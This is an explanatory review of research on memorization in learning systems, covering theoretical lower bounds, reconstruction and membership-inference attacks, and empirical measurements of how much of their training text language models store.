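The other task resembles image labeling. Each example is a string of $d$ bits, and its label is the number of the cluster it belongs to. Each cluster fixes the bits in a few positions, and the rest are random. If a cluster requires a 1 in position 3 and a 0 in position 8, then 00101100 and 11110010 both belong to it.

Brown and colleagues ran experiments with 500 clusters, 500 training examples and strings of 1,000 bits. Each cluster fixed about 17 percent of the bits. Two examples from the same cluster therefore agree in about 585 places, while two from different clusters agree in about 500, give or take 16. This gap is large enough that one stored example is enough to recognize a cluster, and the best strategy is to pick the stored example that most resembles the new one.

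In the game, Alice now has one example from each of many clusters, and Bob must say which cluster his new example comes from. She can't send only the fixed bits, because she can't tell from a single example which bits are fixed. Sending part of each example, say 100 of its 1,000 bits, doesn't work well either. The right cluster will match Bob's example in about 58 places and a wrong one in about 50, give or take 5. A sample of 500 contains about 184 singletons, so around eight wrong clusters will match as well as the right one typically does.

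The proof covers every possible message, however it encodes the examples. It relies on a strong data processing inequality, which limits how much information survives a noisy step. Bob's example is in effect a very noisy copy of one of Alice's. If each position is fixed with probability $\rho$, each bit about Alice's example gives at most $\rho^2$ bits about Bob's. With $\rho=0.17$, the message needs about 35 bits for every bit that helps Bob. Picking one cluster out of 184 takes about 7.5 bits, so a nearly perfect message must hold roughly 250 bits about each example.

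At this size, up to 170 of those bits could describe the fixed positions. The share of positions that are fixed shrinks as examples get longer. With strings of 100,000 bits and a task of the same difficulty, a cluster fixes only about 1,700 positions, but the message must hold about 25,000 bits about each example, so more than 90 percent of those bits must be random detail.

This proof method can't show that a model must store more than about 72 percent of the singletons' bits. Brown and colleagues conjecture that the true figure approaches 100 percent, as it does for next-bit prediction. They proved this for a simpler problem, in which Alice and Bob each have one random string and Bob must decide whether the two strings are more or less similar than expected by chance.

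Someone who knew the distribution could write a far smaller model. It would only need to list 16 of the fixed positions and their values for each cluster. A string from another cluster matches all 16 with a probability of 1 in 65,536, so false matches would be rare even with 500 clusters. For strings of 100,000 bits, the list takes fewer than 300 bits per cluster, compared with the 25,000 the learner uses. A predictor doesn't need the random detail, but a learner with one example cannot find the list.

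Basic next-bit prediction lacks this property, since even someone who knew the distribution would have to store the reference strings. Brown and colleagues therefore devised a variant in which every example from a group has one of two lengths. In this variant, a predictor needs only two positions and the bits found there, about 22 bits in total when $d$ is 1,000. A learner with one example doesn't know the other length, so it must keep at least 379 bits to come within a percentage point of the optimum.

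### Getting the details back out

Brown and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could recover the stored bits. They trained two common kinds of classifier, logistic regression (which has a single layer of parameters) and a small neural network, on the artificial cluster data. The attacker knew the label of a singleton and could submit any string to get the model's probability for each label.

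One attack starts from a random string and goes through it bit by bit, keeping whichever value makes the target label more probable. The other tries both values of a bit in many random strings and takes a majority vote.

| Model | Error on new examples from singleton clusters | Bits wrong after bit-by-bit search | Bits wrong after majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.7% | 0.0% | 33.1% |
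| Neural network | 6.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The better attack on each model recovered more than 97 percent of the singletons' bits. An attacker who knew all the fixed bits and guessed the others would have gotten less than 60 percent right, so the models had stored the random detail. Recovery also depended heavily on the attack. Majority voting missed a third of the bits in the logistic regression model, although all of them could be recovered.

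The neural network stored the singletons' details before it could use them to classify new examples. In one training run, after about 750 updates, it still misclassified almost every new example from the singleton clusters, but an attacker could already recover almost 90 percent of the singletons' bits.

These were small models, and the attacker knew the format of the data. The theorem does not guarantee that a similar attack will work on every model. Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could infer, and the calculation may be too long to carry out in practice. Information about a dataset also need not reveal any single example. For instance, a message that records only where two random $d$-bit strings differ holds $d$ bits of information about the pair, but reveals nothing about either string by itself.

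An attacker may be able to recover a group's string from an accurate next-bit predictor by asking for the first bit, adding the answer to the prompt, asking for the second bit, and so on. Language models generate text the same way. Even here, recovery is not certain, because the model's accuracy is an average over genuine pieces of the string, and early mistakes could cause later ones.

Levi and Dagan (2026), in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners*, identified conditions under which an efficient reconstruction attack must exist. Membership inference does not usually allow reconstruction, because the attacker must already have a candidate to test. In their setting, the attacker designs the data distribution and can therefore list candidates that include every training example. If the membership test almost never gives a false alarm,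 running it on the whole list recovers only real training examples. For distributions with too many possible examples to list, they grouped the examples into a manageable number of categories and showed how to work out one candidate per category from the model.

They applied this to stochastic convex optimization, a class of learning problems in which every local minimum of the loss is also a global minimum. For every learner that is accurate on all distributions, there is some distribution on which their attack recovers a constant fraction of the training set in a practical number of steps. This is a worst-case result, because the distribution is chosen separately for each learner. It also requires the number of values in each example to grow at least as fast as the eighth power of the number of examples, which is far from normal practice.

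In *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) showed that, for the same class of problems, every learner that memorizes has a counterpart that doesn't memorize and has a comparable generalization error. The counterpart compresses the original model by projecting its parameters onto a few random directions and rounding them. This result doesn't show that a learner can avoid memorization and remain accurate, although it may appear to, because generalization error here means the gap between error on the training data and error on new data. A model that doesn't use its training data has no gap but may still be useless. The result also doesn't cover the tasks of Brown and colleagues.

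### How far the assumptions hold

The proofs assume that the groups are independent, so learning about one group doesn't help with another. Without this assumption, a learner may not need to store irrelevant details. Suppose every cluster in the cluster task fixed the same positions, but each cluster had its own values there. In a sample of 500, about 130 clusters appear more than once, and examples from the same cluster would always agree in the fixed positions. A learner could compare these examples to identify those positions, then discard all the random bits, even for singletons.

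Real text has a lot of this shared structure. A model trained on thousands of receipts has evidence that the order number on one receipt won't help it predict another. Independence is therefore probably the assumption that fits language models worst. Brown and colleagues agree that it is a significant simplification, but they believe weaker versions of the theorem would hold without it. In their view, memorization requires only that examples contain both useful and irrelevant information and that the learner can't tell which is which. The second condition is plausible for an unfamiliar kind of document but much less plausible for a receipt.

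The tasks are also highly stylized. Feldman and colleagues point out that each cluster consists of bit strings that match at a few fixed positions, whereas neural networks work with lists of real numbers. They proved a similar bound for clusters of real-valued points scattered around a center, and they argue that language models face such problems all the time. A language model is a classifier because it chooses the next token from a fixed vocabulary. It represents similar passages as nearby points, so natural text forms clusters, many of them rare. The model has to recognize new members of a rare cluster from one or a few examples.

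This argument makes the theorem more relevant to language models, but it applies the theorem to their internal representations of passages rather than the text itself. Those representations may already lack some of the original wording, so the bound alone does not require a model to store a telephone number from a passage.

A learner can have near-optimal accuracy and still make many errors, because it is compared with the best learner that has the same data. In the cluster experiments, both models were wrong on more than a third of all new examples, mainly because many clusters had never appeared in training. A developer who accepts a larger loss of accuracy can store less, as the figures for next-bit prediction show. The loss would fall mostly on rare groups. If all groups are equally common and there are as many training examples as groups, groups with only one training example make up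 about 37 percent of new data, so an overall loss of one percentage point could mean a loss of 2.7 points on those groups.

Brown and colleagues match the number of groups to the sample size. With 500 equally common groups, a sample of 500 contains about 184 singletons (groups with only one example) and a sample of 1,000 about 135, but a sample of 4,500 will probably contain none. Singletons are harder to eliminate in data with a long tail, because a larger sample also brings in new rare groups. The 2021 bound counts only singletons and doesn't quantify what a learner must store about a group it has seen two or three times.

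## When the requirement weakens or disappears

Brown and colleagues' lower bound applies to groups the learner has seen only once. A learner with several examples of a group can compare them and discard some of the details that differ. Feldman and colleagues calculated how quickly the requirement falls as the number of examples grows in three simple problems. In each, the learner receives $n$ examples from a single cluster and must decide whether a new point comes from that cluster or from a fixed background distribution.

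### How two inequalities give a lower bound

If B is a noisy copy of A, a summary of B can't contain more information about A than about B. A strong data processing inequality sets a tighter limit for a particular kind of noise. For every bit of information about B, the summary contains at most $\rho$ bits about A, where $\rho$ is less than 1. Suppose A is a string of random bits, and noise flips each bit with 45 percent probability to produce B. The correlation between the two strings is 0.1, and $\rho$ is its square, 0.01. A summary with 100 bits of information about B then has at most 1 bit about A.

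In the learning problem, B is the training examples and A is a new point from the cluster. They are related only because they come from the same cluster. An accurate model must hold a few bits of information about new points from the cluster to distinguish them from the background. For each of those bits, it must hold at least $1/\rho$ bits about the training examples.

Some of this information may describe the cluster itself, and so does not count as excess. A second inequality limits that part. The training examples are only noisy evidence about the cluster, so at most a share $\tau$ of what the model holds about them can be information about the cluster. Together the two inequalities give

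$$I(X;M\mid P)\;\ge\;\frac{1-\tau_n}{\rho_n}\;I(M;X_{\text{new}})$$

where $X_{\text{new}}$ is the new point. Both $\rho_n$ and $\tau_n$ depend on the number of examples.

In the Gaussian version of the problem, each example is a list of $d$ real numbers. Background points are pure noise, while each number in a member of the cluster is slightly correlated with the corresponding number in the cluster's center. If $d=10,000$ and this correlation is 0.2, two members of the cluster have a correlation of only 0.04 with each other. That is too small to detect in any one position, but by combining all 10,000 positions, a learner with one example can classify new points with an error of about 2 percent.

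With one example, $\rho$ is $0.04^2$, or 0.0016, so each bit about a new point requires 625 bits about the training example. At most 4 percent of those can describe the center, so at least 600 are excess. An error of about 2 percent requires at least 4 bits about the new point, so the model must hold at least 2,400 bits of excess information.

With ten examples, the learner can average them to cancel some of the noise. The average correlates more strongly with new members, so each bit about a new point now requires only 85 bits about the training data. Up to 29 percent of those bits can describe the center, which leaves at least 60 that don't. The minimum falls by a factor of ten, to 240 bits.

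### Three rates

Feldman and colleagues chose the strength of the correlation so that one example is just enough for accurate classification at any $d$. The required excess in the Gaussian problem is then proportional to $d/n$. A simple learner nearly achieves this minimum by averaging the examples and keeping only about $d/n$ of the average's 10,000 numbers. Averaging reduces noise, so fewer numbers are enough. This learner works for up to about $\sqrt{d}$ examples. The lower bound still holds beyond that point, but Feldman and colleagues did not know of a learner that matches it.

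Their second problem uses bits instead of real numbers, and each bit of a member has a slightly better than even chance of matching the center. The proof treats $n$ examples as a single example whose correlation with the center is about $\sqrt{n}$ times as strong. The rate is again about $d/n$ for up to $\sqrt{d}$ examples. But once there are somewhat more than $\sqrt{d}\log d$ examples, a majority vote in each position recovers the center exactly. The learner can then store only the center, which an observer who knows the distribution already has, so the excess drops almost to zero.

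The third problem is the cluster task of Brown and colleagues, in which each cluster fixes about $\sqrt{d}$ positions and leaves the others random. The excess falls much faster in this task, as $d/2^{2n}$. Two examples from a cluster always agree in the fixed positions but disagree in about half of the random ones, which the learner can rule out. Each further example rules out half of the remaining random positions, so the share of fixed positions among those not ruled out roughly doubles. The learner then needs to store only a quarter as many positions, because the signal grows in proportion to the number stored, while the noise grows only as its square root. A learner that stores just enough of the remaining positions comes close to the minimum.

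The table applies these rates to $d=10,000$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Examples from the cluster | Gaussian | Boolean | Sparse Boolean (Brown and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 625 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 3,333 | 156 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | under 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 2,500 | at least 4 | under 1 | – |

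These figures are rough. With one example, the two Boolean problems are identical for the learner, so the difference between 10,000 and 2,500 in the first row comes entirely from the missing constants. The proof for the sparse problem also subtracts any information the model could have about the cluster itself, which may be around 1,000 bits at this size. After the first two or three examples, the sparse problem's column therefore shows what the simple learner stores, not a proven minimum.

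The difference between the columns matters more than the exact numbers. In the sparse problem, comparing two examples reveals much of the irrelevant detail because the useful positions never vary. In the Gaussian problem, every position is slightly useful and very noisy, so no comparison can show that a position is worthless. Feldman and colleagues leave open whether the requirement falls even more slowly in other problems. All three rates assume that the examples are independent. Ten copies of the same receipt all have the same order number, so the learner gains nothing by comparing them.

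### Whether a larger corpus helps

A developer who collects more data gets more examples of known groups, but also the first examples of groups that were missing before. Feldman and colleagues extended their bound to data with many clusters of unequal frequency. For a learner with near-optimal accuracy, the total is roughly

$$\text{excess}\;\gtrsim\;\sum_{\ell\ge 1}(\text{number of groups seen }\ell\text{ times})\times(\text{excess required for }\ell\text{ examples})$$

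In the theorem, groups of a given size contribute less if the learner makes mistakes on them, and nothing if it only guesses.

When all groups are equally common, more data reduces the memorization required. With 500 such groups and 500 examples, the $d/\ell$ rate gives a total of about $242d$, or as much information as 242 whole examples. With 4,500 examples, there are probably no singletons, so the bound of Brown and colleagues no longer requires any memorization, but the $d/\ell$ rate still gives about $64d$. The total falls by almost three quarters, and its share of the data falls from 48 percent to 1.4 percent.

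A long tail changes the result. The next table shows the same sum for Feldman's Zipf distribution with 50,000 groups, again without constants and logarithms.

| Training examples | Required excess, in whole examples | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| 500,000 | 20,000 | 4% |
| 5,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.06% |

The first tenfold increase in data doubles the total. Many of the 50,000 groups were missing from the smaller dataset, and their first few examples add more to the total than the groups already present take away. The second tenfold increase adds only about 9,000 new groups, and even the rarest groups now have about nine examples each on average, so the total falls sharply.

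This calculation keeps the number of groups fixed, as the theorem does. If the number of groups also grew tenfold with the first increase, the required excess would rise about ninefold, to roughly 90,000 examples' worth. Web text is probably closer to this case, since new pages keep introducing new people, products and events. A larger corpus should then reduce what a model must store about a typical example but increase what it must store overall, though we would need measurements to know how closely real models follow this pattern.

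### Knowing more in advance

A learner can also avoid memorization if it starts with information about which variations are noise. *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?* (Cheng and Barber, 2026) studies this in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The paper assumes at least as many weights as training examples, so the model can reproduce every training answer exactly, including the random errors. The learner also has a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights that is set before training.

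The simplest case is a single noisy reading of each of many unknown quantities. Suppose the learner knows only that the quantities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noise in the readings has variance 0.1. The best estimate of each quantity is 91 percent of its reading. The mean squared difference between these estimates and the readings is only 0.009, far less than the noise variance, so the best learner reproduces most of the noise. Its mean squared error on the true quantities is 0.091. A learner that shrank the readings further, until its training error matched the noise variance, would have an error of 0.140.

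If the noise has variance 10, the best estimate is 9 percent of each reading, with a mean squared error of 0.91. Copying the readings would give an error of 10.

For other priors, Cheng and Barber found two thresholds for the noise variance. The first is the variance of the true answers under the prior. When the noise variance is above this threshold, any learner that fits the noise closely does worse than the best learner. The second is the inverse of the prior's Fisher information, which measures how sharply the prior's probability changes from one set of answers to the next. When the noise variance is below this threshold, a learner must fit most of the noise to predict as well as possible. The two thresholds are equal when the prior is a bell curve with the same variance in every direction, as in the example above, where both are 1.

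More specific knowledge can make fitting the noise harmful instead of necessary. If the noise variance stays at 0.1 but the learner knows which 99 in every 100 quantities are almost exactly zero (with a variance of 0.0001), the upper threshold falls to about 0.01 and the lower one to about 0.0001. The noise is now above both, and the best learner leaves 99 percent of it unfitted. The learner can now recognize most of the variation as noise, even though the data is no cleaner.

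There is no simple rule between the two thresholds. In an example from Cheng and Barber, the best training error, relative to the noise, rises and falls repeatedly as the noise increases. Their theorem requires a smooth prior, which looks flat at a small enough scale, so when noise is low enough, even a learner with very specific knowledge must fit the noise.

Training error measures whether a model reproduces its training answers, not how much of each example it stores. The result is therefore closer to Feldman's theorem about labels than to the bounds on excess memorization. The same reasoning applies to stored detail when prior knowledge identifies the irrelevant parts of an example, such as the order number on a receipt. Prior knowledge is less help with an obscure person's birthday, because it can include the fact that birthdays are unpredictable without indicating whether anyone will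 ask about this one.

### Which examples a learner reveals

Researchers disagree about whether accurate learners must memorize in stochastic convex optimization, the class of problems to which Levi and Dagan applied their reconstruction result. The dispute is mostly about membership inference, meaning whether an observer can tell which examples a learner used, rather than how many bits the learner stores.

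*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple problem. Each example is a list of $D$ numbers, each either $+1/\sqrt{D}$ or $-1/\sqrt{D}$. The model is also a list of $D$ numbers, which defines an arrow of length at most 1, and its loss is lower the more closely it points in the direction of the example. The best model points toward the average of the data distribution. A learner needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples to get within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible loss, however large $D$ is.

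To count how many training examples a model reveals, Attias and colleagues paired each one with a fresh example from the same distribution and measured how well the model reveals which of the two the learner used. Livni had already proved that an accurate model's information about its data must grow with $D$, but all of that information could have come from a single long example. The new measure rules this out because each pair can contribute at most one bit.

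They proved that for every accurate learner there is a data distribution on which an observer can identify about $1/\varepsilon^2$ of the training examples from the model, provided $D$ is large enough. An accurate model must point roughly toward the average of the distribution. The learner can estimate that average only from its training examples, so the model also correlates with those particular examples. When $D$ is large, a fresh example has almost no correlation with the model once the observer subtracts the average. The training examples still have some, so the observer can identify them with few false positives.

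More data lowers the share of examples that the model reveals but not the number. For an error of 0.01, that number is on the order of 10,000. A learner with a million examples can train on about 10,000 chosen at random and ignore the rest, which then leave no trace in the model. Attias and colleagues used this strategy to show that their bound is tight.

A learner can also avoid the requirement by accepting a larger error. *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025) compares the best possible error with the best error under differential privacy, which keeps any one example from having much effect on the model. With 10,000 examples of a million numbers each, the best possible error is about 0.01, and the best error with differential privacy is about 0.1. A learner that accepts an error of 0.1 need not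 reveal any examples, but one with an error of 0.02 must reveal about 2,500 of them on some distribution. These figures ignore constants and logarithms. For a wide range of ways to measure the size of models and examples, the paper finds almost no gap between the errors that privacy allows and those that force a learner to reveal its data. For other ways of measuring size, it proves that a threshold exists, but the best error with differential privacy is still an open question.

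A model can reveal an example in this sense while containing little of it. Voitovych and colleagues point out that small changes to the model barely affect the loss in these problems, so a learner can round its parameters and keep far less information than the dataset contains. Memorization as Brown and colleagues define it therefore does not arise.

The sharp threshold is also specific to this class of problems. One of the simplest classification tasks is to learn a cutoff on a number line, with one label below it and another above. No differentially private learner can do this for every possible cutoff on a continuous line. But a learner without differential privacy can find the cutoff while revealing only a tiny fraction of a large training set.

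### A substitute that does not memorize

Sefidgaran and colleagues studied the same problem as Attias and colleagues and concluded that memorization is not necessary for good generalization. They replace a learner's model with a compressed substitute, using a random matrix to reduce the model's $D$ numbers to a list whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples. They then add noise and expand the list back to $D$ numbers. An observer cannot reliably identify a fixed fraction of the training set from the result, because any test that does so with some probability is at least as likely to wrongly flag data that was not in the training set.

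The main theorem guarantees that this substitute has nearly the same gap between training loss and test loss as the original, on average over the random matrices. It guarantees nothing about the test loss itself, so it can't show whether an accurate learner must memorize.

Another theorem, in the paper's appendix, does cover test loss. For any learner and any data distribution, there is a matrix for which the substitute's average test loss is within about $n^{-r}$ of the original's, for any $r$ below one half. The matrix may depend on the distribution, which a real learner does not know.

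This second result conflicts less with the earlier theorem than it seems to. With $n=10,000$ and $r=0.4$, the substitute may lose about 0.025 in accuracy, compared with a best possible error of about 0.01. At an error of 0.025, the bound of Attias and colleagues requires a learner to reveal only about 1,600 examples. Sefidgaran and colleagues count a learner as not memorizing if the number of examples it reveals grows more slowly than the dataset. A learner that reveals $n^{0.8}$ examples meets that standard, even though it still reveals about 1,600 examples here.

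The substitute also drops the earlier theorem's requirement that the model's length be at most 1. At the values of $D$ in the published version of that theorem, the substitute's squared length grows at least as fast as $n^3$. The extra length is mostly random and gives the model large accidental correlations with fresh examples, which hide its correlations with the training data. Sefidgaran and colleagues agree that, for this reason, their result does not contradict the earlier one.

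Some problems in stochastic convex optimization still require memorization when the length limit is removed. Attias and colleagues let learners output a model of any length, but changed the loss to include a penalty equal to the model's distance from the permitted range. They proved that every accurate learner must still reveal information about roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples. With 1,000 training examples, and ignoring constants, the substitute would have a length of about 30,000 and a penalty about as large, while the original loss of a permitted model never exceeds 1.

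## How much of their training text language models store

The lower bounds give the least that a learner must store on certain tasks. A model's size sets its capacity, the largest number of bits it can store about its training data. Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training small language models on strings that contain no patterns.

### Capacity in bits per parameter

Their compression method counts only the bits that a trained model saves beyond those a reference model saves, because savings common to both reflect generalization. The reference model saves nothing on random strings, so everything the trained model saves is memorization. For example, a string of 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits to encode. If a trained model can encode it in 4 bits, the other 700 must be in its parameters.

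Morris and colleagues added up these savings over random datasets of increasing size. The models stored small datasets almost completely. With larger ones, the total reached a ceiling proportional to the size of the model, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with a million parameters could therefore hold about 5,100 of the strings in the example. If it trained on 10,000 of them, it would still hold only 3.6 million bits, an average of about half the information in each string. Doubling the memory for each parameter from 16 bits to 32 raised the ceiling only from 3.51 bits per parameter to 3.83, so most of the additional precision did not store data.

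The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on what it has to store and how long it trains. Allen-Zhu and Li earlier found about 2 bits per parameter for invented biographies when the model saw each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit when it saw each fact 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and finds about 0.8 bits per parameter. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) estimated between 0.5 and 1 for random strings of zeros and ones, some of which appeared far more often than others.

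A recent result from Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, is compatible with a fixed capacity per parameter, though a lower one than 3.6 bits. They looked for the smallest model that could perfectly learn a set of random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object, as in "Paris, capital of, France". The number of facts a model could learn grew exponentially with its width, the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each token, which seems to contradict a fixed capacity. But the models also had a table with one such list for every name in the data, and with 49,920 facts this table held 99 percent of the parameters. When they counted every parameter, they found between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter at the six largest dataset sizes, with signs of leveling off.

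### When there is more text than room

Ordinary text has patterns, which a model can learn instead of storing each document. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on small text datasets memorized until they reached capacity. With more data than that, they stored less about each text and began to generalize. A model at capacity can reduce its loss further only by using the same parameters for many texts, which means learning what the texts have in common. Error on new text rose as the size of the dataset approached the model's capacity, then fell once the dataset exceeded it.

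Commercial models are far beyond this point. A model with 8 billion parameters that stores 3.6 bits in each can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Spread over the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train its Llama 3 models, that is about 0.002 bits per token, or 0.1 bits per fifty-token passage. At 2 bits per parameter, it would be about half that. The largest model in the random-string experiments had only about 20 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation, but even if the true capacity were ten times higher, it would come to only about one bit per passage.

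The total is still large enough to matter to individuals. If the model stored nothing else, 3.6 gigabytes would hold more than 800 million random ten-digit telephone numbers. Alternatively, if ordinary prose takes 3 bits per token to store beyond what general patterns predict, the model could hold about 10 billion tokens word for word, or 0.06 percent of its training data.

In practice there is much less room than this, because the same parameters must also hold grammar, reasoning and general knowledge. Guo and Li (2026) argue in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that structured knowledge crowds out arbitrary facts, leaving orders of magnitude less memory for them than one would expect from the number of parameters. A large model can therefore store only a very small share of the passages in its training text.

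### Repetition, corpus size and timing

Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues gave the standard account of what models store in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). They prompted models with the openings of training passages and checked whether the models continued them exactly. The success rate rose with model size, the number of copies in the training data and prompt length. Each relationship was roughly log-linear, meaning that each doubling of a factor raised the success rate by about the same amount. These trends have mostly held up, but the study used text from the web without controlling how often each passage appeared. Passages with many copies might also be simpler or more famous than those with few, so it is hard to say how much the copies themselves contributed.

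Wei and colleagues designed Hubble to separate these causes. The main set has eight models, one for each combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of text (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data. One version was an ordinary web corpus. The other also contained book passages, recent Wikipedia articles, biographies, court cases, chats and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each of these texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Before inserting them, they removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with these texts, to keep the counts accurate. The insertions made up 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger one.

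When a text appeared the same number of times, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized it less than those trained on 100 billion, on nearly every measure. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. The experiment used only two corpus sizes, so it clearly shows the direction of the effect but can't show that this ratio is all that matters. The 8-billion-parameter models also memorized text from fewer copies than the smaller models did.

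The next table shows how well a simple membership test based on the model's loss picked out passages from little-read books. The model is the largest in the suite and was trained on 500 billion tokens. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Copies in the training data | Membership inference score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.996 |
| 256 | 1.0 |

A single copy left almost no trace that this test could detect. With the smaller corpus, sixteen copies were enough to cause serious leaks. An attacker who put a person's other details in the prompt could then get the 8-billion-parameter model to supply the missing ones almost every time. The attack worked less well with fewer details, which is similar to the 2022 finding about prompt length. A longer prompt makes stored text easier to retrieve without changing what the model has stored.

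When the copies appear in training also matters. Wei and colleagues trained more 1-billion-parameter models, with the additional texts confined to part of the run. A model trained on the texts only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of the run, while one trained on them only in the last quarter memorized more than if they had been spread over the whole run. This also suggests why a larger corpus reduces memorization, since the model trains on more unrelated text between copies and has more opportunity to lose what it stored.

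Recency is only part of the explanation. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that in Pythia, a family of models with public training data, a large part of memorization happens very early, before the models can generalize in basic ways. This is consistent with what Hubble showed, because very frequent sequences account for most word-for-word memorization and later copies can keep reinforcing them. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper on how models change during training, reports that models absorb text most readily 10 to 20 percent of the way through training, although they have more unused capacity before that. This may be because a model has to learn some language before it can store a sentence efficiently. Researchers still have to train a large model to find out reliably which particular sequences it will memorize.

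### Why larger models memorize faster

Greater capacity explains why a larger model can store more text, but not why it needs fewer copies of each text. It may need fewer because it already predicts language better and has less left to learn about each sentence. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained models on 100,000 random 100-bit strings, which have no structure, with frequencies that followed a Zipf distribution. Larger models still learned the strings from fewer presentations, so better language prediction cannot be the only cause.

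All the models also memorized faster as training went on. In the twelve-layer models, the 1,000th most frequent string needed about a twenty-fifth as many presentations as the 10th most frequent. The speedup lasted longer in larger models. Nguyen and colleagues replaced every string with a new one halfway through some runs. Accuracy dropped to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time, and the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some of the new strings from a single presentation.

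To find out what had improved, the researchers examined the two main parts of the one-layer models. Attention combines information from earlier positions in a string, and a feed-forward network uses the result to predict the next bit. By the end of training, a model had forgotten the original strings. But when the researchers restored the feed-forward network saved before the switch and kept the new attention weights, the model recalled those strings at better than chance. The strings were stored mostly in the feed-forward network, while attention had learned a general way to identify the current string. If language models work similarly, the repeated passages in a corpus might make them faster at storing passages that appear only once.

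### Texts seen once

Private details are likely to appear in few places, so whether models memorize unrepeated text is especially important for privacy. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) tracked such text through the training of two models, Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*. They chose complex sequences, which a standard compression program could shrink by less than a fifth, and excluded any that shared a run of 30 tokens with another training example. They then gave the models 32 tokens from each sequence and counted the edits needed to turn the output into the 64 tokens that actually came next.

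The models memorized only a small fraction of these sequences, which tended to persist for the rest of the period studied. Some seemed to vanish during training and came back later, although the model had not seen them again. Adding random noise to the parameters could also bring them back. A test of the finished model can therefore miss text that is still stored.

It is less certain that the models had seen these texts only once. The examples that Duan and colleagues print include a website's disclaimer and an automatic message from a chat room for Ubuntu users, telling a Spanish speaker which channels to try. Both are kinds of text that circulate in many slightly different versions, which a search for 30 identical tokens can miss. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) took 1,000 sequences that a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had memorized, removed every exact copy from the training data and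 trained a new model, which could still complete a significant fraction of them. Prominent among the texts the original model had memorized were software licenses, which exist in many near-identical forms.

### Simple text and rare text

Simple text is easier to reproduce. Duan and colleagues found that models needed fewer repetitions to memorize it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to turn this into a numerical law in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*. They gave models 100 tokens of a training passage and counted the edits needed to correct the model's next 50. For individual passages, the correlation between the tokens' entropy and the number of edits was only about 0.6. They then pooled all the passages that needed the same number of edits and calculated the entropy of each pool. This raised the correlation above 0.9 in the main experiments on four families of models.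 For a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the fitted line runs from 3.7 bits per token for passages the model reproduced exactly to about 10.8 bits for those it got completely wrong.

Pooling removes the variation between passages, so this law describes groups of passages and is little help in predicting whether a model will reproduce a given page. The entropy measure also ignores the order of the tokens. When Huang and colleagues used a compression program that takes order into account, the correlation for the same model was weak and in the opposite direction. More seriously, the score doesn't subtract what a model could have written without training on the passage. For example, a model can easily continue a repetitive list whether or not it has seen the list before.

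This may explain the apparently opposite result from Morris and colleagues, who do make that subtraction. In a dataset without duplicates, they found that the most memorized texts were those with the rarest words, many of them in Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. These texts are hard to predict from the rest of the data, so the model saves many bits by storing them. By contrast, a model may reproduce a repetitive list perfectly while using almost no space to store it. The two results concern different quantities, and the rare-word result fits Feldman's theory of the long tail.

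### How well the measurements fit the theory

In other respects the theory fits poorly. The lower bounds apply most strongly to singletons, but most of the text that models reproduce word for word appears many times in the training data. Some of that text is useful to store. A common software license, for example, will appear again on new pages, and a model that knows it will predict those pages better. But the theory gives no reason to store more about a page that a web crawler happened to save a hundred times than about a page saved once, since exact copies contain no new information. Models nevertheless store the repeated page far more thoroughly.

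The storage required doesn't match the model's capacity either. If singleton passages made up 1 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus, and near-optimal prediction required one stored bit for each of their tokens, a model would need to store 150 billion bits, about five times the capacity of the 8-billion-parameter model. Either such a model is well short of optimal on rare text, or text has enough shared structure that a learner can discard most of the detail. Both are plausible, though larger models recall more obscure facts, which is some evidence for the first explanation.

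The experiments on random strings are the clearest evidence that memorization can be a by-product of training. A learner gains nothing on new random strings by storing old ones, yet the models of Morris and colleagues filled their capacity with them. Ordinary training stores useless detail when there is room, so finding such detail in a model does not show that the model needed it. (The strings used by Nguyen and colleagues are weaker evidence on this point, because each one could appear again, and storing it then paid off.)

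Storing an example did harm in one case. The test questions Hubble inserted into the training data included WinoGrande, a set of sentence puzzles that come in nearly identical pairs. Models trained on one puzzle in a pair did worse on the other than on entirely new puzzles. But the puzzles are designed so that a small change in wording reverses the answer, whereas rare examples in Feldman's theory usually resemble others with the same label.

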